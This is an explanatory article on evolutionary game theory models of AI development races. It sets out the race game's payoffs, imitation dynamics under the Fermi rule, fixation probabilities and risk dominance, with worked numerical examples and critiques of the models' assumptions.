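# Evolutionary game theory models of AI development races

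## What an evolutionary model of an AI race is

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread through a population as its members copy more successful ones. Since 2019 a small group of researchers has used it to model races to develop artificial intelligence. In these models the population consists of developers, which may represent companies, laboratories or states. Some take safety precautions and others skip them to move faster. They compete for the reward of finishing first, and those who do badly tend to copy those who do well. Researchers use the models to find the conditions under which unsafe development becomes common, and to compare that outcome with the behaviour that would benefit the group most.

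### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two companies are racing to bring the same AI product to market. The first to finish wins a prize worth 10, and they split it if they tie. Precautions cost 1 and slow the work down, so a company that takes them always loses to one that does not. But a company that skips them has a 0.4 probability of a failure that wipes out whatever it has won, and its rival does not get the prize instead. These numbers are invented, and the payoffs in the published models have more parts. The table shows a company's average earnings, depending on its own conduct (rows) and its rival's (columns).

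| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 4 | −1 |
| **Unsafe** | 6 | 3 |

Two safe companies split the prize of 10 and spend 1 each, so each ends up with 4. An unsafe company facing a safe one takes the whole prize but keeps it only six times in ten, for an average of 6, while the safe company wins nothing and loses the 1 it spent. Two unsafe companies take 5 each and also keep it six times in ten, for an average of 3 each.

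A *strategy* is a player's full rule for what to do. Here it is just "safe" or "unsafe", but in a race of many rounds it can depend on what the rival did before. A *payoff* is what a player gets when its strategy meets another's. An *equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In the table, both companies being unsafe is an equilibrium, since a company that switched to safe would drop from 3 to −1. Both being safe is not, since either company could go from 4 to 6 by switching to unsafe. The only equilibrium therefore gives each company 3, when each could have had 4. Situations like this, in which players acting in their own interest all end up worse off, are called *social dilemmas*.

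The best-known game in game theory is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* (Pereira, Han and Lopes, 2021), two suspects get six years each if both keep silent and eight years each if both confess. If only one confesses, he gets two years and the other gets ten. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve eight years.

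Whether the race is a dilemma depends on the numbers, however. If the chance of failure falls from 0.4 to 0.1, each company still chooses unsafe work, but the two now earn 4.5 each, more than they would if both were safe. This is no longer a dilemma, at least if no one else is harmed. If the chance rises to 0.7, an unsafe company earns only 3 against a safe rival and 1.5 against an unsafe one. There are then two equilibria, one with both companies safe and one with both unsafe, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one will occur.

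### From choosing to copying

In classical game theory, the players know the payoff table and reason about each other's choices. Much work on technology races still takes this approach. For example, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster. The question is what pace each firm would pick, given that the other is choosing its own pace just as carefully.

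An evolutionary model replaces two companies that reason about their choices with many companies that each have a settled habit of working safely or unsafely. They meet at random in races, see what others earn, and occasionally switch to the habit of a company that is doing better. They don't need to know the payoff table or foresee anything. The analyst studies whether the share of companies that work safely rises or falls, rather than what a single company would choose.

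With a failure probability of 0.4, the answer is the same as the classical one. In a large population where half the companies are safe, the safe ones earn 1.5 on average and the unsafe ones 4.5. The unsafe ones also earn more at every other mix, so companies keep copying them until no safe company remains. A population that started out earning 4 per company ends up earning 3, even though each switch looked like an improvement to the company that made it.

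The change of question matters more at 0.7, where there are two equilibria. If a share *x* of the population is safe, a safe company earns 5*x* − 1 on average and an unsafe one earns 1.5 + 1.5*x*. The two are equal when *x* is 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Above that share safe conduct spreads, and below it unsafe conduct does. In a population that is 60 per cent safe, for example, safe companies earn 2 and unsafe ones 2.4, so imitation moves the population toward all being unsafe and earning 1.5 each, although they would earn 4 each if all were safe. In a finite population the result depends on chance as well as on the starting share, because companies sometimes copy a rival that earns less or try something new, and a run of such accidents can push the population across the threshold. The models of AI races include both kinds of error.

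The model's dynamics arise because a strategy's payoff depends on how many others use it. In *Evolutionary game theory*, Han (2023) calls this "frequency dependent selection" and describes it as the distinguishing feature of problems that suit the method.

### From animal contests to social learning

The method comes from biology. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals of the same species rarely fight to the death. In many snake species, males wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer crash their antlers together but don't attack when an opponent turns away and exposes its side. Biologists usually explained this restraint by its benefit to the species. That explanation requires selection to act on whole groups, which Maynard Smith and Price thought was effective only in rather special circumstances. They wanted to know whether restraint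 could benefit the individual animal.

Maynard Smith and Price programmed five strategies into a computer. "Hawk" always uses dangerous tactics, while "Mouse" never does and flees from any opponent that does. "Retaliator" uses dangerous tactics only if its opponent does so first. "Bully" and "Prober-Retaliator" try dangerous tactics to see whether the opponent will give way. They simulated 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen pairings, with 60 points for a win, −100 for a serious injury, and small amounts for scratches and for time saved. The points stood for reproductive success, so animals using a high-scoring strategy would leave more descendants, who would use it too.

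Hawks averaged −19.5 among other Hawks, while a Mouse among Hawks averaged 19.5, so a population of Hawks cannot last. Retaliators got 29 from one another, while a Hawk among them got −18.1. Restraint backed by retaliation therefore benefited the individual, and explaining it did not require an appeal to the good of the species.

The idea of an *evolutionarily stable strategy* comes from this work. Roughly, it is a strategy that no rare newcomer can outperform once nearly everyone uses it. Write E(*I*, *J*) for the payoff to strategy *I* against strategy *J*. Then *I* is stable if, for every other strategy *J*, E(*I*, *I*) is greater than E(*J*, *I*), or if the two are equal and E(*I*, *J*) is greater than E(*J*, *J*). The second condition covers newcomers who do just as well as the residents and might multiply by chance. In the original example, Retaliator fails this condition against Mouse.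 A Mouse among Retaliators earns 29, the same as they do, and a Retaliator does no better against a Mouse than another Mouse does. Mice can therefore spread by chance, and once they exceed 7 per cent of the population, Prober-Retaliator, which exploits them, displaces Retaliator.

The result also depended on the risk of injury and the penalty for retreating. Maynard Smith and Price noted that Hawk becomes stable if a single dangerous move injures the opponent nine times in ten instead of one time in ten. Hawk also does best if retreating is as harmful as a serious injury, as it would be for an animal that fights only once in its life, with everything at stake. A race with one finish and one large prize is closer to that single fight than to the repeated fights of deer.

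The mathematics of evolutionary game theory does not require genes. Game theory began in economics, and Cold War strategists later used it. When researchers brought its evolutionary branch from biology back to the study of people, its terms took on new meanings. Pereira and colleagues treat strategies as something that either genes or "memes", habits that people copy from one another, can carry. When memes carry them, a payoff is success that others can observe, imitation replaces reproduction, and a mutation is a player trying something different. Researchers call this process *social learning*, and the AI race models rely on it throughout.

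A business practice can spread by imitation only if others can see it and what it earns. Biological models don't need this assumption, because a gene spreads whether or not any animal notices which others are doing better. But a developer that cuts corners on safety has good reason to hide it.

### Why AI races

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) made the case for a theoretical model partly on the grounds that data on how AI developers behave under competition were not easily available. It appealed to the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that the effects of a technology are hard to predict until it is well developed and widely used. Researchers could not observe when developers would neglect safety or what would stop them, but they could at least use a model to work out what to expect under stated conditions.

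The tools also already existed. Researchers studying the evolution of cooperation had spent decades examining how selfish behavior displaces helpful behavior in a population, and what reverses this. They had studied conditional strategies such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. They had also modelled reward and punishment, by fellow players or by an institution with a budget, and agreements that players make before a game and pay compensation for breaking. Pereira and colleagues report that in their earlier studies of such agreements, penalties had to reach a certain size to work, and raising them further had no added benefit.

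Other researchers had applied similar methods to climate change, but an AI race is somewhat different. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2019) argued in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* that everyone shares the risk in the climate models, whereas in an AI race a team that ignores safety mostly endangers its own product, and the winner gains a large advantage over the rest. It is debatable whether the risk is that private, and the baseline paper also tested a version in which it is shared. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts also criticised the existing models of AI races. The main one, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, derives how much teams in equilibrium will skimp on safety to win, but does not consider how teams adapt over time or what effect incentives might have.

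### The research programme and its questions

The programme began with *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*. The Anh Han of Teesside University, Luís Moniz Pereira of the Universidade Nova de Lisboa and Tom Lenaerts of the Université Libre de Bruxelles presented the paper at a conference on AI and ethics in Honolulu in January 2019. They used "bidding war" to mean the competition to be first with a powerful AI. Teesside's record of the paper links it to a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The grant, titled "Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race", ran from November 2018 to July 2021.

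Han and colleagues set out an agenda with three parts. The first was a basic model to show which strategies emerge in a race, and how the answer changes with the number of teams, their beliefs about the risk and differences in their ability. The second was about incentives among developers, and asked whether teams could hold one another to a safety agreement, for example by refusing to share knowledge with violators or by damaging their reputation. The third was about institutions. Since a regulator is expensive to set up, they asked when peer pressure alone would be enough, and how peer pressure and a regulator would work together.

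A supplement to the agenda already contained a small model and its first results. In a population of 100 teams, some always took precautions, some never did, and some began safely and then copied their rival's last move. Teams that never took precautions dominated over a wider range of risks when the prize was larger and when skipping precautions gained them more speed. The teams that copied their rival fared no better than the others. This was surprising because, in studies of cooperation, this kind of reciprocity usually protects those who practise it. Han and colleagues attributed the result to the safe opening move, which gives the rival a lead in a race.

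Francisco C. Santos of the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon joined the three for the full version, the baseline race model on which most later models build. A preprint appeared in July 2019, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published *To Regulate or Not* on 22 November 2020. The published version is worded more carefully. Its subtitle refers to "an idealised AI race" instead of "the race for AI supremacy", and its abstract calls the race "alleged". The abstract also refers to the Thomas theorem, a sociological principle that a belief, true or false, becomes real in its consequences, so developers who think they are in a race will behave as if they were.

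In the baseline paper, Han and colleagues mainly ask when the conduct that spreads by imitation differs from the conduct that would leave developers better off on average. They ask this separately for races that will end soon and races that will go on for a long time. They argue that regulation has something to correct only where the two kinds of conduct differ, and that elsewhere it may do harm by holding back useful work. In a popular article for The Conversation, *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, members of the group observe that there are hundreds of AI races, for products as different as marketing software and weapons, and that a government needs to know which to regulate. Later papers added sanctions and rewards, voluntary commitments, networks of developers, and regulators and users who act for reasons of their own. Most of this work, too, comes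 from the same four researchers and their collaborators.

The same article overstates the case when it describes the simulations as a way to "predict how real-world AI races might pan out". The baseline model is an idealisation, and Han and colleagues list some of what it leaves out. For example, the discovery of unsafe work might delay the whole field, and a goal as broad as human-level AI might need the results of several races, each on its own schedule. In the 2019 version every team can afford to work either safely or unsafely, whatever its funding, though a rich laboratory that takes precautions may well outrun a poor one that does not. More importantly, the results are conditional. They show that unsafe development will spread if skipping precautions brings a certain gain in speed and a certain level of risk. A forecast would need measured values for both, and Han acknowledges that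 such data are usually missing early in a technology's development, when a regulator would most want them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which put human players into a version of the race, still described direct empirical evidence on the behaviour as limited.

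## The race game: speed, cost, prize and risk

Developers copy those that earn more, so most of the baseline model's results follow from the race's payoffs. The race is between two developers. Unlike the two-company example, it lasts many rounds, has payoffs in every round as well as at the finish, and includes a chance that someone discovers the unsafe work.

### The rules

Reaching the goal takes *W* development steps. In every round each developer either takes precautions or skips them. A safe round costs *c* and completes one step. An unsafe round costs nothing and completes *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. A developer that is always safe therefore needs *W* rounds to finish, and one that is never safe needs only *W*/*s*.

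Developers also earn money from their intermediate products. Each round, the two developers divide a fixed market benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds. The first to complete the last step wins the prize *B*, and developers that finish at the same time split it.

Unsafe work carries two risks. One is discovery, which happens with probability *p_fo* in each unsafe round. Customers then refuse the product, and the developer earns nothing from the market in that round. The other is a setback that wipes out everything the developer gained in the race, including the prize. The probability of a setback is *p_r* times the fraction of rounds in which the developer skips precautions, so a developer that is unsafe half the time faces a risk of *p_r*/2.

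| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | Steps to the goal, and rounds a safe developer needs | 100 |
| *c* | Cost of precautions in one round | 1 |
| *s* | Speed of an unsafe developer (a safe one has speed 1) | 1.5 |
| *b* | Market benefit that the two developers share each round | 4 |
| *B* | Prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
| *p_fo* | Chance per round that someone discovers unsafe work | 0 |
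| *p_r* | Chance that an always unsafe developer loses everything | 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9 |

Han and colleagues use the same illustrative values of *W*, *c*, *s*, *b* and *B* in many of their calculations. The values were not measured from any real race.

A developer has only two possible speeds, and the only way to go faster is to skip safety precautions. It cannot take half of the precautions, and better staff or more computing power does not make it faster. Speed and safety therefore conflict by assumption. The conflict would be weaker if some precautions saved time, for instance by catching faults early.

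### What one round pays

The table gives a developer's average earnings from one round, leaving aside the prize and the setback.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | −*c* + *b*/2 | −*c* + (1 − *p_fo*) · *b*/(*s* + 1) + *p_fo* · *b* |
| **Unsafe** | (1 − *p_fo*) · *sb*/(*s* + 1) | (1 − *p_fo*²) · *b*/2 |

Two safe developers each pay *c* and take half the market. If only one is safe, they divide the market in proportion to their speeds, 1 and *s*, so the safe developer gets 1/(*s* + 1) and the unsafe one gets *s*/(*s* + 1). If someone discovers the unsafe work, the safe developer gets the whole market.

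When both developers are unsafe, each earns something only if it goes undetected, which has probability 1 − *p_fo*. It then gets half the market if its rival also goes undetected and all of it if its rival is caught. Its average payoff is (1 − *p_fo*) · [(1 − *p_fo*) · *b*/2 + *p_fo* · *b*], which simplifies to the last entry in the table.

With the example's values and no chance of discovery, two safe developers earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. When a safe developer faces an unsafe one, the safe one earns 0.6 and the unsafe one earns 2.4. A developer therefore earns more per round by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, and both earn more when both are unsafe than when both are safe. Precautions only reduce earnings here, since no customer in the model pays extra for a safer product. The only reasons to take them are the chance of discovery and the setback.

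When the probability of discovery is *p_fo* = 0.5, an unsafe developer still earns slightly more in a round than a safe one against a safe rival (1.2 compared with 1). Against an unsafe rival, however, the safe developer now earns more (1.8 compared with 1.5), because it has the market to itself half the time.

### What the whole race pays

The model compares the three strategies from the 2019 agenda: "always safe" (AS), "always unsafe" (AU) and "conditionally safe" (CS), which starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. Han and colleagues divide each developer's total earnings by the number of rounds the race lasted, so a prize is worth more per round if it arrives sooner. This matters later for judging what is good for the group.

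Write π_SS for the one-round payoff when both are safe, π_SU for a safe developer facing an unsafe one, π_US for an unsafe developer facing a safe one, and π_UU when both are unsafe. The average payoff per round to the strategy in each row is then:

| | Against AS | Against AU | Against CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AS** | *B*/(2*W*) + π_SS | π_SU | *B*/(2*W*) + π_SS |
| **AU** | (1 − *p_r*) · [*sB*/*W* + π_US] | (1 − *p_r*) · [*sB*/(2*W*) + π_UU] | (1 − *p_r*) · [*sB*/*W* + (*s*/*W*) · (π_US + (*W*/*s* − 1) · π_UU)] |
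| **CS** | *B*/(2*W*) + π_SS | (*s*/*W*) · (π_SU + (*W*/*s* − 1) · π_UU) | *B*/(2*W*) + π_SS |

Two safe developers finish together after *W* rounds and split the prize *B* equally, which gives each *B*/(2*W*) per round. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize in *W*/*s* rounds, or *sB*/*W* per round. The factor 1 − *p_r* is the unsafe developer's chance of keeping what it has won. The longer entries describe a race between AU and CS, in which CS is safe for the first round and both are unsafe for the remaining *W*/*s* − 1 rounds.

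*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), the first preprint of the baseline paper, has the same two payoff tables as the revised preprint that Han and colleagues released in January 2020. However, its appendix mistakenly uses π_US as the payoff for unsafe developers when it compares a population of them with a population of safe developers. The unsafe developers are facing each other, so they should earn π_UU. The difference is negligible in a short race. In a very long race without monitoring, the example's values would put the risk above which safety is better for the group at 0.58 instead of the correct 0.5. The revised preprint corrects the comparison. The old expression remains in one of its later formulas, but doesn't affect the result because another condition in the same formula is stricter.

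In the preprints, the race length *W* is a fixed number of rounds. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) instead describes a race that may end after any round. Another round follows with probability ω, so the average length is 1/(1 − ω), or 100 rounds when ω = 0.99. Developers cannot know how close the finish is. The payoff formulas for AS and AU are the same as in the preprints, except that they leave out discovery.

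### A worked example

With the values in the first table, two safe developers each get 5,000 from the prize, or 50 per round over 100 rounds. They also earn 1 per round from the market after paying for precautions, so they average 51 per round.

An unsafe developer facing a safe one finishes in 66⅔ rounds. If it avoids a setback, it averages 152.4 per round, with 150 from the prize and 2.4 from the market. The safe developer averages 0.6. Two unsafe developers facing each other average 77 each if they avoid a setback, with 75 from the prize and 2 from the market.

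| Strategy and rival | Average per round | *p_r* = 0.6 | *p_r* = 0.75 | *p_r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS or CS against AS or CS | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| AS against AU | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| CS against AU | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| AU against AS | 152.4 · (1 − *p_r*) | 61.0 | 38.1 | 15.2 |
| AU against CS | 152.0 · (1 − *p_r*) | 60.8 | 38.0 | 15.2 |
| AU against AU | 77 · (1 − *p_r*) | 30.8 | 19.3 | 7.7 |

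At a setback risk of 0.6, the race is a social dilemma. A developer facing a safe rival can raise its average payoff from 51 to 61 by cutting corners on safety, but if both do so, they get 30.8 each.

At a risk of 0.75, a developer facing a safe rival no longer gains by cutting corners, which brings only 38.1. A developer facing an unsafe rival still does better by being unsafe, with a payoff of 19.3 rather than 0.6. There are therefore two equilibria, one with both developers safe and one with both unsafe. Both equilibria also exist at 0.9, where an unsafe developer loses everything nine times in ten but still averages 7.7 against an unsafe rival, compared with 0.6 for a safe developer. Which equilibrium a population reaches depends on the copying process, which favours unsafe development at 0.75 and safe development at 0.9.

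The prize dominates all of these figures because it is 25 times the 400 that the market pays out over 100 rounds. The direct cost of precautions therefore hardly matters. If they were free, two safe developers would average 52 instead of 51, and the temptation at a risk of 0.6 would remain. Being slower hurts a safe developer far more, even when the difference in speed is small. With *s* = 1.01, an unsafe developer would take the whole prize from a safe one and average about 103 · (1 − *p_r*), which is more than 51 unless the risk exceeds about one half.

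Discovery has little effect for the same reason. If *p_fo* is 1, someone exposes the unsafe work in every round. The developer then earns nothing from the market, but discovery does not slow it down or disqualify it from the prize, so it averages 150 · (1 − *p_r*) against a safe rival. At a risk of 0.6 that is 60, more than the 51 it would get by being safe. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher rule, under which a discovered developer loses its market income in later rounds too, and their results for short races did not change.

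All this depends on the length of the race. If it took a million steps, the same prize would be worth about 0.01 per round, and market income and discovery would determine the outcome.

### Why copying a rival gains so little

Where reciprocity does protect cooperators, it works because retaliation in all the later rounds costs an exploiter more than it gained in the first.

In a short race the retaliation comes too late. After the first round AU has completed 1.5 steps and CS has completed 1. CS then stops taking precautions and both move at 1.5 steps per round, so the gap of half a step never closes. AU finishes after 66⅔ rounds, while CS would need 67 and gets none of the 10,000. Copying AU raises CS's average payoff from 0.6 to 1.98 and lowers AU's, before the setback is counted, from 152.4 to 152.0. Both changes are small next to a prize worth 150 per round. Han and colleagues point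 out that AU beats any strategy that takes precautions in even one round. With only two speeds, a developer that has fallen behind cannot catch up.

The lead is very small, though. CS is always behind by 1 − 1/*s* of a round, which is less than one round however long the race lasts. If the model counted only whole rounds, both developers in the example would reach step 100 in round 67 and split the prize, and CS would do far better. The weakness of reciprocity in short races thus depends on the assumption that a developer who is ahead by a fraction of a round takes the whole prize. That assumption may be reasonable for a patent, but it is less convincing for a product whose second-placed maker could still find customers.

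The model also favors CS by assuming that players who use it always know what their rival did in the previous round, even when *p_fo* is 0 and nobody else can find out. A real developer would often have to guess.

The payoff table also exempts CS from the risk of a setback. Against AU, CS skips precautions in all but the first round, about 98.5 per cent of the race, so by the model's rule it should face nearly the full risk. In the incentives paper, Han and colleagues tie the risk to the precautions that the winning team omitted, which may explain the exemption, since CS does not win. Applying the risk to CS's unsafe rounds would cut its average payoff from 1.98 to about 0.8 at a risk of 0.6. The omission matters little in a short race, but in a long one, where nearly all income comes from the market, it makes reciprocity look better than it would under the stated rule.

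### A setback without warning

In the baseline version, a setback takes an unsafe developer's entire gain but never leaves it in debt.

A safe developer also gains nothing when its unsafe rival fails. It earns 0.6 whether *p_r* is 0.1 or 0.9, because the prize disappears along with the rival's other gains. The model's results depend heavily on this assumption. If the safe developer could instead continue to step 100 and claim the prize whenever its rival suffered a setback, it would average about 61 per round at a risk of 0.6, twice the 30.8 it would get by cutting corners as well. Taking precautions would then be the better reply to an unsafe rival, and a safe developer could easily invade a population of unsafe ones. The assumption suits a race in which the first finisher closes the field for good, even if its own product later fails, but it is much less suited to a race that leaves room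 for a second attempt.

The timing of the setback varies between versions. In the 2019 preprint, Han and colleagues assume that a disaster can occur only after all *W* steps are complete, and they leave smaller, earlier accidents for later work. The January 2020 text describes a setback during the race. The payoffs are the same in both versions because the formulas multiply a developer's earnings by its chance of keeping them.

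Developers do not learn about the risk while they race in either version. There are no near misses, and no developer becomes more careful because its last product failed. CS responds only to what its rival does, not to signs of danger. The risk affects conduct only afterwards, when developers compare average earnings and copy one another. Because those averages already include the true value of *p_r*, the population responds to the risk as if it had been measured correctly, even though no developer knows what it is. If setbacks are rare but severe, a real company looking for a rival to imitate would mostly see rivals that cut corners without suffering a setback.

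## How strategies spread through the population

Han and colleagues model the copying in a fixed population of *Z* developers, usually 100. The population is *well-mixed*, meaning every developer is equally likely to race against or copy any other. The examples here use the payoffs from the worked example and, at first, only two strategies, "always safe" and "always unsafe".

### One comparison

In each time step the model picks two developers at random. The first compares its average earnings with those of the second, and then either copies the second developer's strategy or keeps its own. The probability of copying is

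1 / (1 + exp(−β · (other's earnings − own earnings))).

This formula is called the *Fermi rule*. In *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) took it from statistical mechanics, where β is the inverse of a temperature. Here β is the *selection strength*. If β is zero, the developer ignores earnings and copies with probability one half. If β is very large, it always copies a developer that earns more and never copies one that earns less. At intermediate values, it sometimes copies a worse strategy.

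A developer's earnings depend on how many others are safe. Write Π_US for what an unsafe developer averages over a whole race against a safe one, and likewise for the other pairings. If *k* of the *Z* developers are unsafe, the average earnings of each type are:

- unsafe: P_U(*k*) = [(*k* − 1) · Π_UU + (*Z* − *k*) · Π_US] / (*Z* − 1)
- safe: P_S(*k*) = [*k* · Π_SU + (*Z* − *k* − 1) · Π_SS] / (*Z* − 1)

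The −1 appears because no developer races against itself.

Suppose that one unsafe developer appears among 99 safe ones, with a setback risk of 0.6. All its rivals are safe, so its average payoff is 61.0. A safe developer averages 50.5, slightly less than 51, because one of its 99 possible rivals is unsafe. The difference is 10.5. With β at 0.1, a safe developer that compares itself with the unsafe one copies it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.05)), or about 0.74. If the unsafe developer compares itself with a safe one, it switches to safe development with probability 0.26.

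Most time steps change nothing, because the model usually picks two safe developers. The chance of picking a safe developer first and the newcomer second is 0.99 × 0.01. The number of unsafe developers therefore rises from one to two with probability 0.0073 in any step, and falls to zero with probability 0.0026. As unsafe conduct spreads, everyone's earnings fall, but safe developers' earnings fall faster. The gap between the two groups' earnings grows to 20.5 when half the population is unsafe and to 30.5 when only one safe developer is left.

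### The chance of taking over

If no new strategies appear, copying eventually leaves everyone with the same strategy. The *fixation probability* is the chance that a single newcomer's strategy spreads to everyone. Traulsen and Hauert derive this probability in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008).

Let φ(*k*) be the chance that unsafe conduct eventually takes over when *k* developers are unsafe, so that φ(0) = 0 and φ(*Z*) = 1. Let T⁺(*k*) and T⁻(*k*) be the chances that *k* rises or falls by one in a step. The chance of eventual takeover must, on average, be the same after a step as before it, which means that

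T⁺(*k*) · [φ(*k* + 1) − φ(*k*)] = T⁻(*k*) · [φ(*k*) − φ(*k* − 1)].

Each additional unsafe developer therefore raises the chance of takeover by γ(*k*) = T⁻(*k*)/T⁺(*k*) times as much as the one before. The first raises it by φ(1), the second by γ(1) · φ(1), the third by γ(1) · γ(2) · φ(1), and so on. All these increases must add up to 1, so the newcomer's fixation probability is

ρ_U = φ(1) = 1 / [1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)…γ(*Z* − 1)].

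Under the Fermi rule, γ(*k*) is exp(−β · [P_U(*k*) − P_S(*k*)]), because the chance of picking a mixed pair is the same in both directions and cancels out.

If developers copy each other at random, every γ is 1 and the fixation probability is 1/*Z*, or 1 per cent in a population of 100. In the example, γ(1) is 0.35 and the later values are smaller. The sum in the brackets is about 1.53, so the unsafe strategy spreads from one developer to the whole population with probability 0.65. Nearly all the risk of it dying out comes at the start, and once three developers are unsafe, the probability that it takes over is 0.96.

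### Rare newcomers and uniform states

Copying cannot reintroduce a strategy that has disappeared, so the models add *mutation*, in which a developer occasionally switches to a random strategy instead of copying another developer. Han and colleagues assume that mutation is so rare that each new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before the next mutation occurs.

Assuming that mutation is rare makes the calculation much easier. A population of 100 developers with three strategies has 5,151 possible compositions, but if mutation is rare enough, it spends almost all its time in the three where every developer uses the same strategy (AS, AU or CS). *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum* uses the same approximation for a game with 16 strategies, where a full analysis was not feasible.

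The population moves from one uniform state to another whenever a newcomer takes over. With *n* strategies, a mutating developer is equally likely to choose any of the other *n* − 1, so the chance of moving from state *i* to state *j* is 1/(*n* − 1) times the fixation probability of a *j* newcomer among *i* developers. The *stationary distribution* gives the long-run share of time that the population spends in each state. These are the shares at which the population enters each state as often as it leaves. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) proves, for a more general class of games, that exactly one such distribution exists.

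The preprints order the subscripts of ρ inconsistently, which matters for anyone reproducing the calculation. Han and colleagues define ρ with the resident strategy first and the newcomer second, but swap the order when they write the probabilities of moving between states. Read literally, the formula would reverse the direction of every takeover, although their reported results fit the correct direction.

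*Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (2008) describes the balance between two strategies. The share of time the population spends all unsafe, multiplied by the fixation probability of a safe newcomer (ρ_S), must equal the share it spends all safe, multiplied by the fixation probability of an unsafe newcomer (ρ_U). The unsafe share is therefore ρ_U/(ρ_U + ρ_S), which depends only on the ratio of the two fixation probabilities.

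### Risk dominance

This ratio has a much simpler formula than either probability. A lone safe developer among 99 unsafe ones takes over exactly when the 99 fail to, so ρ_S = 1 − φ(*Z* − 1). That is also the last of the increases in the derivation above, which equals ρ_U · γ(1)γ(2)…γ(*Z* − 1). Under the Fermi rule, multiplying the γ's means adding their exponents, and so

ρ_U/ρ_S = exp(β · *D*), where *D* is the sum of P_U(*k*) − P_S(*k*) for *k* = 1, 2, …, *Z* − 1.

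*D* adds up the earnings advantage of unsafe developers over every mixed state of the population. Each state counts once because a takeover in either direction must pass through all of them. Substituting the formulas for average earnings gives

*D* = ½ · [(*Z* − 2) · (Π_UU − Π_SS) + *Z* · (Π_US − Π_SU)].

When *Z* is large, the difference between *Z* and *Z* − 2 hardly matters. *D* is then positive when

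Π_US + Π_UU > Π_SS + Π_SU.

If this inequality holds, unsafe conduct *risk-dominates* safe conduct, meaning it invades a safe population more easily than safe conduct invades an unsafe one. Each side of the inequality is the sum of one row of the payoff table, so half of each side is a strategy's average payoff when half its rivals are safe and half are unsafe. In a large population, the strategy with the higher average payoff against this even mix therefore prevails over the long run.

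| Setback risk | Row sum, safe | Row sum, unsafe | *D* | Which risk-dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 51.6 | 91.8 | 2,028 | Unsafe |
| 0.75 | 51.6 | 57.4 | 319 | Unsafe |
| 0.9 | 51.6 | 22.9 | −1,390 | Safe |

At 0.75 and 0.9, the race has two equilibria, and risk dominance selects one of them regardless of which gives the group the higher payoff. At 0.75, it selects the one in which developers earn 19.3 instead of 51. A safe developer earns only 0.6 against an unsafe one, and risk dominance gives this payoff the same weight as the 51 that a safe developer earns against another safe one.

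An advantage of the Fermi rule, Traulsen and Hauert point out, is that risk dominance determines the more likely direction of takeover for any β above zero. A larger β increases the favoured strategy's advantage but never changes which strategy is favoured. In the Moran process, a common alternative in which successful individuals reproduce and their offspring replace others, risk dominance determines the more likely direction only when selection is weak.

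A strategy can be favoured in this sense even when a newcomer using it is unlikely to take over. With β at 0.01 and a risk of 0.75, an unsafe newcomer takes over a safe population about once in 520 attempts, and a safe newcomer takes over an unsafe one about once in 12,600. Both rates are below the 1 in 100 expected if everyone copied at random. The population still spends 96 per cent of its time unsafe, because that state is harder to leave than to enter.

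The third strategy, CS, makes it easier for a population to escape unsafe conduct. At a risk of 0.9 and β of 0.1, an AS newcomer takes over an unsafe population about once in 6,600 attempts, while a CS newcomer does so about once in 900. The stationary distribution does not show this difference because AS and CS earn the same when no one is unsafe, so the population drifts between them and spends about half its time in each. The advantage of CS depends on its exemption from the setback. Without that exemption, CS would earn about 0.2 against AU, less than the 0.6 that AS gets, and would be less likely than AS to take over an unsafe population.

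### Very large populations and very long times

Many evolutionary models use the *replicator equation* instead. It describes a population so large that chance plays no part. If *x* is the unsafe share of the population, its rate of change is

*x* · (1 − *x*) · (P_U − P_S).

The unsafe share grows whenever unsafe developers earn more than safe ones, and it changes fastest when both types are common and the difference in earnings is large. Traulsen and colleagues showed that the Fermi rule leads to a similar equation as the population grows, with random fluctuations shrinking in proportion to 1/√*Z*. This equation replaces the earnings difference with tanh(β · (P_U − P_S)/2), which levels off when the difference is large. According to *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010), the two equations match in form only when selection is weak. With two strategies,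 however, the share always moves in the same direction under both equations, and only the speed differs.

At a setback risk of 0.6, the replicator equation and the stationary distribution give the same result. Unsafe developers earn more than safe ones whatever the mix of the two, so any unsafe minority grows until it takes over the population.

At 0.75, the replicator equation and the stationary distribution appear to conflict. Unsafe developers earn more only once they exceed about 41 per cent of the population, so under the replicator equation a population that starts 10 per cent unsafe becomes entirely safe and stays that way. But in the stationary distribution, with β at 0.1, the population is unsafe practically all the time.

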